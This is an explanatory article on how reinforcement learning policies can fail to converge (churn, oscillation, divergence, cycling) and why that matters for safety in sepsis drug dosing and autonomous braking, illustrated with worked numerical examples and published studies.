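# Safety requirements for convergent decisions in medical and self-driving reinforcement learning systems

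## What does it mean for a learned decision to converge?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial, error and reward. Supervised learning requires people to supply correct answers for the program to reproduce. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for how things turned out, which makes it attractive where nobody knows the best answer in advance. Researchers have used it to play video games and run simulated robots and, mostly in experiments, to recommend drug doses in intensive care and brake cars for pedestrians. Erratic dosing or braking can injure someone, so engineers want to know whether the program's decisions converge, or settle. The word "converge" has at least four meanings, and a system can converge in one sense but not in another.

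### The parts of a decision problem

Most work in the field starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation that changes over time, partly in response to what the program does. It has a set of states, which describe the situation at a given moment, and a set of actions the program can take. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history, which is what "Markov" means. Each action brings a reward, a number that is high for good results. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives rewards less weight the further off they are. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

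*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds such a process from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 716 states, most of which group together patients with similar vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours the program picks one of 25 actions, each combining a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Survival earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 1, so the expected total reward is the probability of survival. In this model, that probability is 0.78 when doses are picked at random and 0.88 under the best possible policy. The first figure overstates how well random dosing would work, because the model treats a dose that doctors rarely gave in a state as an average of the doses they gave more often. The paper presents the model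 as a way to test algorithms and warns against using it to guide treatment.

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road, in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five readings. Every tenth of a second, the program picks either no braking or a deceleration of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared. The reward includes a penalty for slowing down, which is larger when the pedestrian is further away, and a large penalty for a collision, which grows with the square of the car's speed. The designer has to balance the two, because the wrong weights make the driving either too cautious or reckless. Later designs add other terms. *How to Brake?* (2025) includes a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes,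 and *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) combines safety, legality, efficiency and comfort.

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. The value function is the total future reward to expect from a state, or from an action taken in it, if the system then goes on following its policy. Written out, the value of a state s is

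V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the successive rewards, and γ is the discount factor. A greedy policy takes whichever action has the highest value. Many training methods alternate between estimating the values of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those values. When a problem is small enough for exact calculation, this alternation eventually arrives at an optimal policy, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain. Most real problems have far too many states for that. Developers then fit a neural network to estimated values, and the guarantee no longer holds in general.

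### Four ways of failing to settle

Training converges when the policy or value function stops changing, apart from ever smaller corrections. In a simulation by Chae and colleagues, collisions were rare, so the program had few to learn from and its policy kept fluctuating. When they added a separate memory that replayed collisions, the total reward levelled off after 2,000 training episodes. A developer who watches the reward curve during training will catch this kind of failure to converge.

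A flat learning curve is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, though, because the policy can keep changing after the score levels off. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy policies before and after single training updates in programs that were learning Atari games. In a typical run, one update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states, and in about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped moving. The researchers, who called this effect policy churn, had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Training a network on a small batch of examples also shifts its outputs for states outside the batch, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the resulting changes in values and in policy cause further changes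 in each other.

Policy oscillation is a different pattern, in which training keeps cycling among several policies. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term chattering for cases where the policy keeps cycling even though the network's parameters converge. A developer would notice churn or chattering only by comparing the policy's actions from one update to the next. Policy changes during training are not always a defect. Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps a program explore, and that performance often collapsed when they removed both churn and deliberate random actions. These changes matter for safety once somebody has to pick a policy to release.

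Even if every training run settles, separate runs may settle on different policies because training starts from random numbers. The variation can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, differing only in their random starting point. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed by more than chance would explain. In medicine, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, repeatedly trained a dosing program on the same sepsis records. The policies agreed fairly well about fluids but differed in how often they recommended vasopressors, and their estimated values were too similar to give a reason to prefer one. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*,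 warn that policies with similar scores may also differ in how they fail. Finding these differences requires training more than once and comparing the actions. A hospital with a single installed copy would probably find out when the manufacturer retrained the model and the new version gave a different dose for the same readings.

Action oscillation occurs when a well-trained program picks different actions at consecutive steps although the state has barely changed. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated highway car that keeps shifting between lane-change and speed commands. The paper measures oscillation by the share of steps at which the action differs from the one before. This measure is crude because it also counts changes that the traffic required. Passengers would feel the switching at once,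 and a test engineer could find it in the logs, but Chen and colleagues note that developers often miss it because they judge a policy by its total reward alone.

To control engineers, convergence usually means that the patient or vehicle settles. Vernade and colleagues give the standard definitions. A target state is an equilibrium if the system, once there, stays there under the policy. It is stable if a system that starts close by remains close, and asymptotically stable if the system also moves towards the target over time. For a patient the target might be a blood pressure, and for a car a standstill short of the crossing. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not require stability, and *KCRL* (2022) notes that even a fully trained policy has no formal guarantee of it. Evidence of whether the system settles appears during use, and some of it comes late. Fluids and vasopressors can change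 blood pressure immediately, but Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, point out that the effect on the kidneys may take hours or days to show.

The more a system does alone, the less closely people watch it. Festor and colleagues compare levels of autonomy in cars and drug dosing. At level 1, the clinician sees a recommendation and can ignore it. At level 2, the system changes the doses while a doctor continually checks, much as a driver keeps both hands on the wheel while the car follows its lane. From level 3, nobody watches continuously, so the system has to detect its own uncertainty and call for help, and at level 4 there is no human backup. A recommendation that flips back and forth is a nuisance at level 1, but at level 3 the system may change the dose several times before anyone looks.

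### Two actions worth 10.0 and 9.9

A small example shows how these failures can occur separately. Suppose a system meets the same state at every step and has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.1 each time, action B gives none, and the discount factor is 0.99. Always choosing A is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10.0. Choosing B once and A from then on is worth 0.99 × 10.0 = 9.9. The difference in value between the best and second-best actions, here 0.1, is called the action gap.

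If the estimate for A is 0.2 too low, the program scores A at 9.8 and B at 9.9, and picks B. This 2% error reverses the decision, yet it would hardly show on a graph of the values. Kolomeytsev (2026) gives the general limit in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*: an error can change the greedy action only where the action gap is at most twice the size of the error. With a gap of 0.1, errors of just over 0.05 are enough if A's estimate is too low and B's is too high.

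If the estimate for A drifts between 9.8 and 10.2 as training continues, the preferred action keeps changing from update to update, but a copy frozen at any moment would always choose the same action and so show no action oscillation. If two runs instead settle, one with A at 10.0 and the other with A at 9.8, both have converged but their policies disagree. Action oscillation needs at least two states, such as two almost identical blood pressure readings. If the estimate for A is right at one reading and 0.2 too low at the other, the frozen policy switches actions whenever the pressure fluctuates between them. Run-to-run variation would still be zero if every training run produced exactly that policy.

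The effect on the patient or the car is a separate matter, because it depends on what A and B physically do. If they are neighbouring doses of a slow-acting drug, the body may smooth out the switching between them. A policy that never switches can hold a dose constant while the patient gets worse. A system can also be stable while its controller is still learning. In model-reference adaptive control, an older engineering method, the controller keeps adjusting its own settings during use so that a machine follows a chosen pattern of behaviour. Vernade and colleagues explain that, under the method's assumptions, the signals stay within bounds and the tracking error shrinks to zero, although the settings need not converge. In their simulation, the damping of the controlled system suddenly falls to a hundredth of its former value, and the controller adjusts and keeps tracking.

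Near-ties can lead to large losses when the wrong choice is repeated. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that where the gap is small, confusing the two actions is more likely, but the loss from the wrong choice is small. That is right for a single choice. In the example, however, a system that picks B at every step earns nothing, so an error of 0.2 loses the full 10.0. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) contains a similar two-state problem, in which a small error in the estimates can produce the worst possible greedy policy. Switching between actions may also do harm, such as jolting a passenger, which the values leave out unless the designer put it into the reward.

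When a clinician makes the final decision, software can show that several actions are nearly tied. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) computes a range of actions with comparable value instead of a single recommendation. A closed-loop controller, which acts repeatedly without a person approving each step, still has to pick one action each time.

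### Convergent, bounded, predictable and safe

Training can settle on a bad policy. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, constructed three tiny problems with one real decision each, left or right, where right is worth 2 and left is worth 0. In one of them, a standard training method switches between left and right forever. In another, the result depends on the starting policy. In the third, training settles on left from every starting point, even though the method could represent the better policy and its values exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, also list convergence to the worst policy as a known behaviour of common methods.

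The sepsis work has a less artificial case. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, the trained programs recommended vasopressors or fluids at every time step. Lu and colleagues call this "an obviously harmful strategy" and attribute it to the programs' inability to account for the dangers of accumulated treatment. More training on the same inputs would not supply the missing treatment history.

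Convergence is different from boundedness, predictability and safety. A system is bounded if its actions, or the measurements that result from them, stay within stated limits. It is predictable if the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same output. Bragg and Habli (2018) say in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that most safety standards assume systems of this kind. Safety concerns harm, so it depends on the patient or the road as well as the software. Bragg and Habli define a hazard as a potential source of harm and an accident as the harm that results when a hazard is not sufficiently controlled. They add that an incorrect output is not always unsafe.

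A pump that gives everyone the same moderate dose is bounded and perfectly predictable, but it may still harm a patient who needs none. Hussing and colleagues make the same point about their measure of consistency between runs. A policy that always outputs the same thing would score perfectly on it, so they insist on pairing the measure with a second criterion such as reward.

A policy can be bounded and predictable without being optimal. A car that always brakes somewhat early loses time, but its safety may be easier to guarantee than that of a car that brakes at the ideal instant. According to Vernade and colleagues, control engineers have traditionally put stability ahead of optimality, partly because their field has produced many designs that were optimal in theory but too fragile to use.

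### Learning before use and learning during use

Most of this assumes a frozen model, which the developer trains on past records or in a simulator and then releases with no further learning. If the model also chooses its actions without randomness, it is predictable in Bragg and Habli's sense. But a system that keeps learning in use may decide differently tomorrow than it does today. Failures that a developer would otherwise find in the laboratory can then occur in the ward or on the road. Medical regulators treat continuing learning as a separate issue.

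There are practical reasons to train a system before it is used. Festor and colleagues note that ethics and patient safety allow little trial and error on patients, and that no simulator reproduces the human body faithfully enough. Dosing programs therefore learn mainly from records of what clinicians did. Braking programs can crash in simulation instead, as the one by Chae and colleagues did. Bragg and Habli caution that a system forbidden to try certain actions might not discover the safest one. They suggest letting it learn in simulation, but acknowledge that simulation differs from reality. For a system that does change during use, they ask for evidence that each change is safe or, failing that, that the system can move safely to a fallback with limited functions.

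Freezing a model ends policy churn but does not reduce action oscillation or instability, and run-to-run variation returns whenever the developer retrains. The timing of the freeze can also matter. If a dosing or braking program churned at the late-training rate that Schaul and colleagues measured on Atari games, stopping training one update later would change the preferred action in about one state in twenty.

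## Why can training fail to settle on one policy?

The simplest programs keep their value estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. The best-known way to fill in such a table is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. After every step, the program corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and each update moves the estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way to the target.

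In the example with two actions worth 10.0 and 9.9, suppose the table wrongly holds 9.8 for A and 9.9 for B. The target for A is 0.1 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.901, and the target for B is 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.801. Trying A raises A's estimate and trying B lowers B's, so A soon overtakes B and the greedy policy is right again.

### When a table converges

The estimates converge to the optimal values if the table is finite, the program keeps trying every action in every state forever, and the step sizes shrink at the right rate. The steps must add up to infinity, or the estimates could stop moving before a bad starting estimate is corrected. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random noise averages out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, because their sum never exceeds 1.65.

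*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves convergence for a program that picks its own training actions, and calculates how fast the error shrinks. The proof assumes that random actions can lead from any state to any other, and that every action always has a minimum probability. A fixed set of hospital records cannot meet the second condition. If doctors never gave a certain dose in a certain state, Q-learning never corrects the entry for that dose in that state.

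Convergence relies on the Bellman update, which replaces every entry in the table with its average target, shrinking the largest difference between any two tables. If the entries of two tables differ by at most 10, their highest entries for the next state also differ by at most 10, and averaging over possible next states cannot widen the difference. Both tables use the same rewards, so the rewards cancel out when the updated tables are compared. A discount factor of 0.99 then reduces the difference to at most 9.9. An update that always shrinks differences by such a factor is called a contraction. Repeating it brings every starting table towards the same final one, which holds the optimal values. A hundredfold reduction in error takes about 460 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 44 at 0.9.

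Q-learning applies a noisy version of this update, one entry at a time. Once the errors are smaller than half the smallest action gap, the greedy policy stops changing.

### What breaks when a function replaces the table

A braking program handles too many combinations of speed and position to store a value for each in a table, so it calculates the values with a function. The simplest kind, a linear function, describes each state with a few numbers called features, multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight, and adds the results. A neural network learns its own features. In both cases, changing one weight changes the values of many states.

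The program now has to follow each Bellman update with a fit, because the function may not be able to produce the updated values. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) explains how this combination can fail. The fit never increases the error averaged over the states in the training data. The Bellman update is sure to shrink that average only if the data contain each state as often as the policy would visit it. With other data, the update can increase the average error, and the fit may not undo the increase.

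Their example has two states and no decisions. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of 0. The function multiplies each state's feature, 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, by a single weight w, so it estimates their values as w and 2w. Setting w to 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Both states lead to state 2, which has an estimated value of 2, so both have a target of 1.98. A new weight of 1.98 would fit state 1 exactly, and 0.99 would fit state 2. Fitting both states equally means choosing the new weight w′ that minimises

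(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

which gives w′ = (6/5)γw. Each round therefore multiplies the weight by 1.188. After ten rounds it has grown about 5.6-fold, and after a hundred rounds about 30 million-fold. It shrinks to the correct value only if the discount factor is below 5/6. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) reports the same divergence for ordinary Q-learning with small steps and a discount factor of 0.9.

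Whether training converges depends on how often each state is updated. A system left to run would leave state 1 after one step and then stay in state 2. Training on state 2 alone multiplies the weight by 0.99 each round, so the weight shrinks. By Asadi and colleagues' formula, training at this discount factor converges as long as state 1 accounts for less than about 4% of the updates.

### The deadly triad

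This divergence comes from combining three techniques, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook. Function approximation means calculating values with a function instead of storing them in a table. Bootstrapping means updating an estimate from other estimates, as Q-learning does with its target. Off-policy learning means training on data from a policy other than the one whose value the program is estimating.

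Training in the example would settle if any one of the three elements were removed. If the values were stored in a table, each would shrink separately. Without bootstrapping, the program would fit the rewards it observed, which are all zero, and get the answer at once. If the data came from the system's own behaviour, nearly all updates would concern state 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, learned successfully although it combined bootstrapping with function approximation. TD-Gammon trained on games it played with its current policy.

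A dosing program that learns only from hospital records is learning off-policy, because the records come from doctors' decisions rather than its own. If it uses Q-learning with a neural network, it also relies on bootstrapping (updating its estimates from other estimates) and function approximation, which together with off-policy learning can make training diverge.

Combining just two of the ingredients can be unsafe when the policy changes during training, although the survey states that any two are safe together. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso (2011) constructed cases in which TD(1) and Sarsa(1) diverge with a greedy policy, even though these methods learn from complete outcomes and do not bootstrap. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also warns that training on a program's own behaviour can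 diverge, because each change in the network alters the data it learns from next.

However, Asadi and colleagues note that divergence is rare in practice, even with complicated networks. The triad makes divergence possible, and the features and the data determine whether it happens.

### What newer proofs add

In 2024 Meyn proved that the weights in linear Q-learning, which researchers had long believed could grow to infinity, stay bounded if the program picks its training actions in a particular way. The program must favour actions with higher estimated values, give every action some chance, and stop its preferences from becoming ever sharper as the weights grow, but the algorithm needs no other change. Liu and colleagues have since calculated how quickly the weights approach the bounded region. Meyn's proof does not contradict the two-state example, because that example fixes the share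 of each state in the data regardless of how the system behaves. The proof does not cover learning from hospital records for the same reason. Even when the weights stay bounded, the policy may still not settle, because they can keep moving inside the bounded region.

Convergence to a single point requires stronger assumptions. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a 2008 paper reposted online in 2026, gives conditions for such convergence when the data come from one fixed policy that tries every action. Liu and colleagues point out that the proof also requires this policy to be nearly optimal already. For a dosing program, that would mean doctors were already treating patients almost as well as possible.

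*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead treats training as a system that switches between update rules as the greedy policy changes. Its test uses the joint spectral radius, which measures the fastest long-run growth that any order of switching could produce. If that number is below one, the averaged update, without sampling noise, has a single fixed point and approaches it exponentially fast. Because the test includes orders of switching that would never occur in training, a method could fail it and still converge.

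All these results assume that the state contains everything relevant to the future. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) drops this assumption, which would not hold for a sepsis program whose state omits past treatment. Estimates of a fixed policy's value still converge if long-run averages stabilize. Q-learning with a linear function still has no general guarantee of convergence.

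### Target networks and other changes to the update

The deep Q-network (DQN), used in much of the work on Atari games, has all three ingredients of the triad. Its designers added two stabilisers. Experience replay stores past steps and trains the network on random samples of them. A target network, a copy of the main network that receives its latest weights only occasionally, calculates the training targets. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these made learning "stable enough in practice" without removing the underlying instability.

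Freezing the targets does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state example, each round held the old weight fixed while fitting the new one, and the weight still grew. Asadi and colleagues prove that training with a target network converges if the fitting error is more sensitive to the new weights than to the frozen ones, but the example fails this condition at 0.99.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of linear Q-learning that combines a target network with truncation, which cuts off values at a fixed limit. Its answer still contains any error that arises because its linear function can't represent the true values exactly. Halving the rest of the error takes roughly four times as much data.

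Baird, who published a well-known six-state case of divergence in 1995, proposed minimising the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation directly. That method converges, but to a different answer. The multi-Bellman method applies the Bellman update several times before each fit. In the two-state example, n updates multiply the weight by (6/5)γⁿ, so the weight shrinks only if this value is below 1. That takes two updates at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, which is closer to what a slow-acting treatment would need, it takes 19.

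### Cycling between policies

Even if the weights stay finite, the policy may not settle. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dimitri Bertsekas explains this with what he calls the greedy partition, which divides the possible weight settings into regions that share the same greedy policy. Evaluating a policy changes the weights. If evaluating policy 1 moves them into the region of policy 2, and evaluating policy 2 moves them back into the region of policy 1, training alternates between the two forever.

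*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) gives an example with four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3, in which the system can try to move left or right. The best policy heads for the middle. Suppose training starts with a policy that always goes right. The system then spends about 89% of its time in state 3 and 0.1% in state 0, so a fit weighted by these frequencies mostly ignores the left end. The fit wrongly ranks state 0 above state 1, and the greedy policy becomes "always left". Evaluating that policy causes the same mistake at the right end, so training returns to "always right" and keeps alternating between two poor policies.

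Giving the four states equal weight leads to the best policy in two rounds, although equal weighting made the two-state example diverge. Training on data from the system's own behaviour helps keep the learned weights finite, but it also produces poor estimates for rarely visited states, and those errors can keep the policy cycling.

Chattering can occur with a single weight, x. Suppose the program follows policy 1 when x is positive and policy 2 when x is negative. Training under policy 1 moves x towards −1, and training under policy 2 moves x towards 1. If the training steps are small and shrink over time, x settles at 0, the border between the two policies, while the program keeps switching between them.

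Bertsekas traces the cycling to a loss of monotonicity. With exact calculation, raising the estimated values of some states can never lower the updated value of any state. Fitting a function to the values can break this rule, because the best overall fit may require lowering one state's value to match a higher value at another.

Cycling also weakens the provable guarantees on performance. If each evaluation is accurate to within δ in every state, the policies eventually come within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of optimal, where γ is the discount factor. If the policy converges, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bounds are 198 and 1.98, so the first is useless in a problem where the best policy earns 10. Bertsekas adds that such bounds are often pessimistic, but that there is often no way to check how good the policies in a cycle are.

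One way to guarantee convergence is aggregation, which groups similar states and solves the smaller problem exactly. The sepsis model, with 716 states, is small enough to solve this way. Some error remains, however, because patients in the same group may need different treatment.

### Why one update changes so many actions

Policy churn, or repeated changes in the greedy action, can occur without divergence or a cycle. Schaul and colleagues reported in 2022 that each update to a DQN changed the greedy action in 10% of states. At that rate, the action changes about a million times per state over ten million updates. Table-based methods on toy problems needed about one change per state in all of training.

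*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* looked for the cause by changing one part of the set-up at a time. Churn remained when the researchers trained a good policy on data from a fixed source, so shifting data were not the main reason. It also remained when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed total rewards, which removes one ingredient of the deadly triad. Churn fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear function on top. A training method that widens the action gap also reduced it. They concluded that the most likely cause is the use of deep networks with noisy updates. In 2023, Kapturowski and colleagues responded by adding a network output that learns to imitate the network's policy, to make the behaviour more robust.

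*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, published in 2024, gives a formula for how much one update changes the value of a state outside the training batch. To a first approximation, the change is the error being corrected at a state in the batch, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the network links that state to the one outside. The network may strongly link two patients with similar readings even if they need different doses.

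The same paper describes a problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that discourages large changes in the probability of each action. PPO checks these changes only for states in the current batch, so the policy can move beyond the limit undetected in other states, including those from earlier training. Developers should therefore not treat PPO's limit as a bound on how far the whole policy has moved.

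The paper's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises changes in the network's outputs for them. It reduced churn in all the main tests and usually improved scores. On a simulated robot hand that learned from human demonstrations, the average score over twelve runs rose from 81 to nearly 100, and its standard error fell from 13.5 to 2.0. On one large maze, however, a version of CHAIN scored 27, compared with 30 without it, a difference within the margin of error. The paper does not prove that the policy will stop changing under CHAIN, which can penalise output changes only for the states it samples.

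### When a safety limit causes the cycling

Adding a safety requirement to training can introduce a new cycle, even in a finite problem with exact calculation. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) gives an example in which a program should finish an episode quickly while keeping the probability of failure at or below 0.85. This limit is far too high for real driving, but it keeps the example small. The program has a choice in only one state, where it can go left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. Going left ends the episode sooner but fails more often, and the program may return to the same state and have to choose again.

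| Choice now | Failure probability if it goes right on later visits | Failure probability if it goes left on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Right | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Suppose the current policy is to go right. Going left once and right on later visits has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit, so the program switches to left because it is faster. But the new policy goes left on every visit, which raises the probability to 0.89 and breaks the limit, so the program switches back to right. At the next check, left looks acceptable again. The program checks each switch as if the old policy will still apply on later visits, but the switch changes the policy for those visits too.

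A policy that chose at random could just meet the limit by going left about 82% of the time. Lee and colleagues rule this out because they want a deterministic policy, which is easier to explain. They also warn that developers can mistake this cycling for ordinary randomness in training, particularly when using a neural network, where they don't expect exact convergence.

Recursive constraints address this failure by keeping every earlier safety check in force. The program first calculates the probability of failure within one step, which does not depend on the policy for later steps, and then extends the calculation to two steps, three steps and so on. It excludes any action whose failure probability exceeds the limit at any of these horizons. The set of permitted actions is finite and can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, the program solves an ordinary problem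 with fewer actions, and the policy converges as the horizon grows.

The guarantee holds for a finite problem with a known model of how actions lead to outcomes. The method tends to overestimate the risk, so it may exclude safe actions. In a simulated walk along a cliff, with limits around 0.8, the simple method often classified its policy as safe when the true failure probability was above the limit. This did not happen with recursive constraints. Lee and colleagues leave function approximation and learning without a model to future work.

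### Limiting each change of policy

Another family of methods tries to ensure that no update makes the policy worse. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that could crash if its developer released an updated policy without checking it. The paper uses "policy oscillation" to mean any drop in performance during training, which is broader than cycling among the same policies.

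Conservative policy iteration, the classic method of this kind, moves only part of the way to the greedy policy:

new policy = ζ × greedy policy + (1 − ζ) × old policy

With ζ at 0.1, the system follows the greedy policy's choice 10% of the time and the old policy's choice otherwise. If the greedy policy's actions are better on average in the states that the old policy visits, a small enough ζ guarantees that the mixture performs at least as well as the old policy. The best value to use is

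ζ = (1 − γ)²A / (γδD)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. A is the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the old policy's. D is the largest difference in this advantage between any two states, and δ is the largest disagreement between the policies in any state, which reaches 2 if they never choose the same action there.

The steps can be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average advantage of 0.1, D = 1 and δ = 2, the step size ζ is about five in a million. Calculating D and δ also requires searching every state, so researchers have applied the guaranteed version only to small problems. The mixed policy picks some of its actions at random, which is another drawback for anyone who wants predictable decisions.

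Zhu and colleagues make the calculation easier by rewarding each new policy for staying close to the last one. This limits how far successive policies can differ, and that limit can replace the search over all states. For simplicity, their derivation assumes that the estimated values have no errors, although it can include a known bound on them. For deep networks, where such a bound is hard to find, they add rules of thumb. The Atari experiments show that the method can trade some performance for steadier learning, but they don't guarantee that every update improves the policy.

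*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) gives a guarantee for policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. Its algorithm chooses how much to change the policy and how many trials to run before each update, so that with high probability no new policy performs worse than the last. The proof covers common types of randomised policy and assumes bounded rewards. The guarantee requires more data because extra trials make the estimate of the best direction less noisy, and a physical system has to run those trials in the real world.

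Papini and colleagues also assume that the reward fully captures the danger and that the starting policy is already safe. They measure performance as the average total reward over all starting situations, so a dosing program could meet the guarantee by improving survival overall while giving worse doses to a small group of patients. The policy can also keep changing, as long as the average does not fall.

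## Why are unstable decisions dangerous in medicine?

Most dosing policies learned by reinforcement learning have never been used to treat a patient. Researchers train and test them on hospital records, in which patients received the doses their doctors chose, regardless of what the policy recommended. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2025), an overview of 34 systematic reviews, found that most AI for intensive care was still at an early stage, with little prospective testing (tests planned in advance, on new patients). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) calls for such testing before hospitals use reinforcement learning in care. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (2026) describes a policy for sedating elderly burn patients that has not yet been tested in a randomised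 trial.

Insulin policies have gone furthest in clinical testing. In 2023, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reported a trial of a learned policy in 16 patients. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the fall the policy caused.

A larger trial by Ying and colleagues, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), ran from October 2021 to September 2022 and randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to five days of insulin doses from either a computer system or senior endocrinologists. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the computer and 73.6% with the doctors, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*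 (2026). That review describes the system as driven by machine learning, a broader category than reinforcement learning, so the trial is stronger evidence for computer-recommended insulin doses in general than for the learned policies discussed here.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a large public database of US intensive care records. The policy's states are groups of similar patients, and its actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, which the ICU-Sepsis model later reused.

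Critics objected to its four-hour time steps, its assumptions about how patients change and the difficulty of interpreting its recommendations. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, tried to address these objections with one-hour steps and a different learning method. They also pointed out that variation arises before any reinforcement learning starts, because k-means clustering, the usual method of grouping patients, begins from random points and gives a slightly different grouping each time. They ran it 50 times for each of 19 numbers of groups, and the resulting 950 groupings differed in how well a program could learn from them.

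Some of the AI Clinician's developers also built a version with a deep Q-network, which became the starting point for a study of sudden dose changes. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and Gordon, 2022) later assessed the safety of the AI Clinician itself.

### What a sudden change does to the body

Norepinephrine, a commonly used vasopressor, narrows the blood vessels. Jia, Burden and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020) that its half-life, the time in which the amount in the body falls by half, is only seconds or minutes. If the half-life is two minutes, about 3% of the drug remains ten minutes after the pump stops. A patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug can therefore deteriorate long before the next four-hourly recommendation.

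A sharp drop in the dose of a vasopressor can cause dangerously low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack. A sharp rise can cause high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, stroke or fluid in the lungs. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually. The order of withdrawal may also matter. Jia and colleagues cite a randomised trial in patients recovering from septic shock who were taking two vasopressors, norepinephrine and vasopressin. Low blood pressure was more common when doctors tapered norepinephrine first, and the difference was large enough for the researchers to stop the trial early.

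A drug's half-life also determines how much its level in the patient varies when a policy oscillates between actions. Suppose a policy gives a drug for four hours, then stops it for four hours, and repeats. With norepinephrine, a vasopressor, the amount in the blood swings between its full level and almost nothing. With a drug whose half-life is four hours, it eventually swings between one third and two thirds of that level. Intravenous fluids have a half-life of hours, so Jia and colleagues concentrated on vasopressors.

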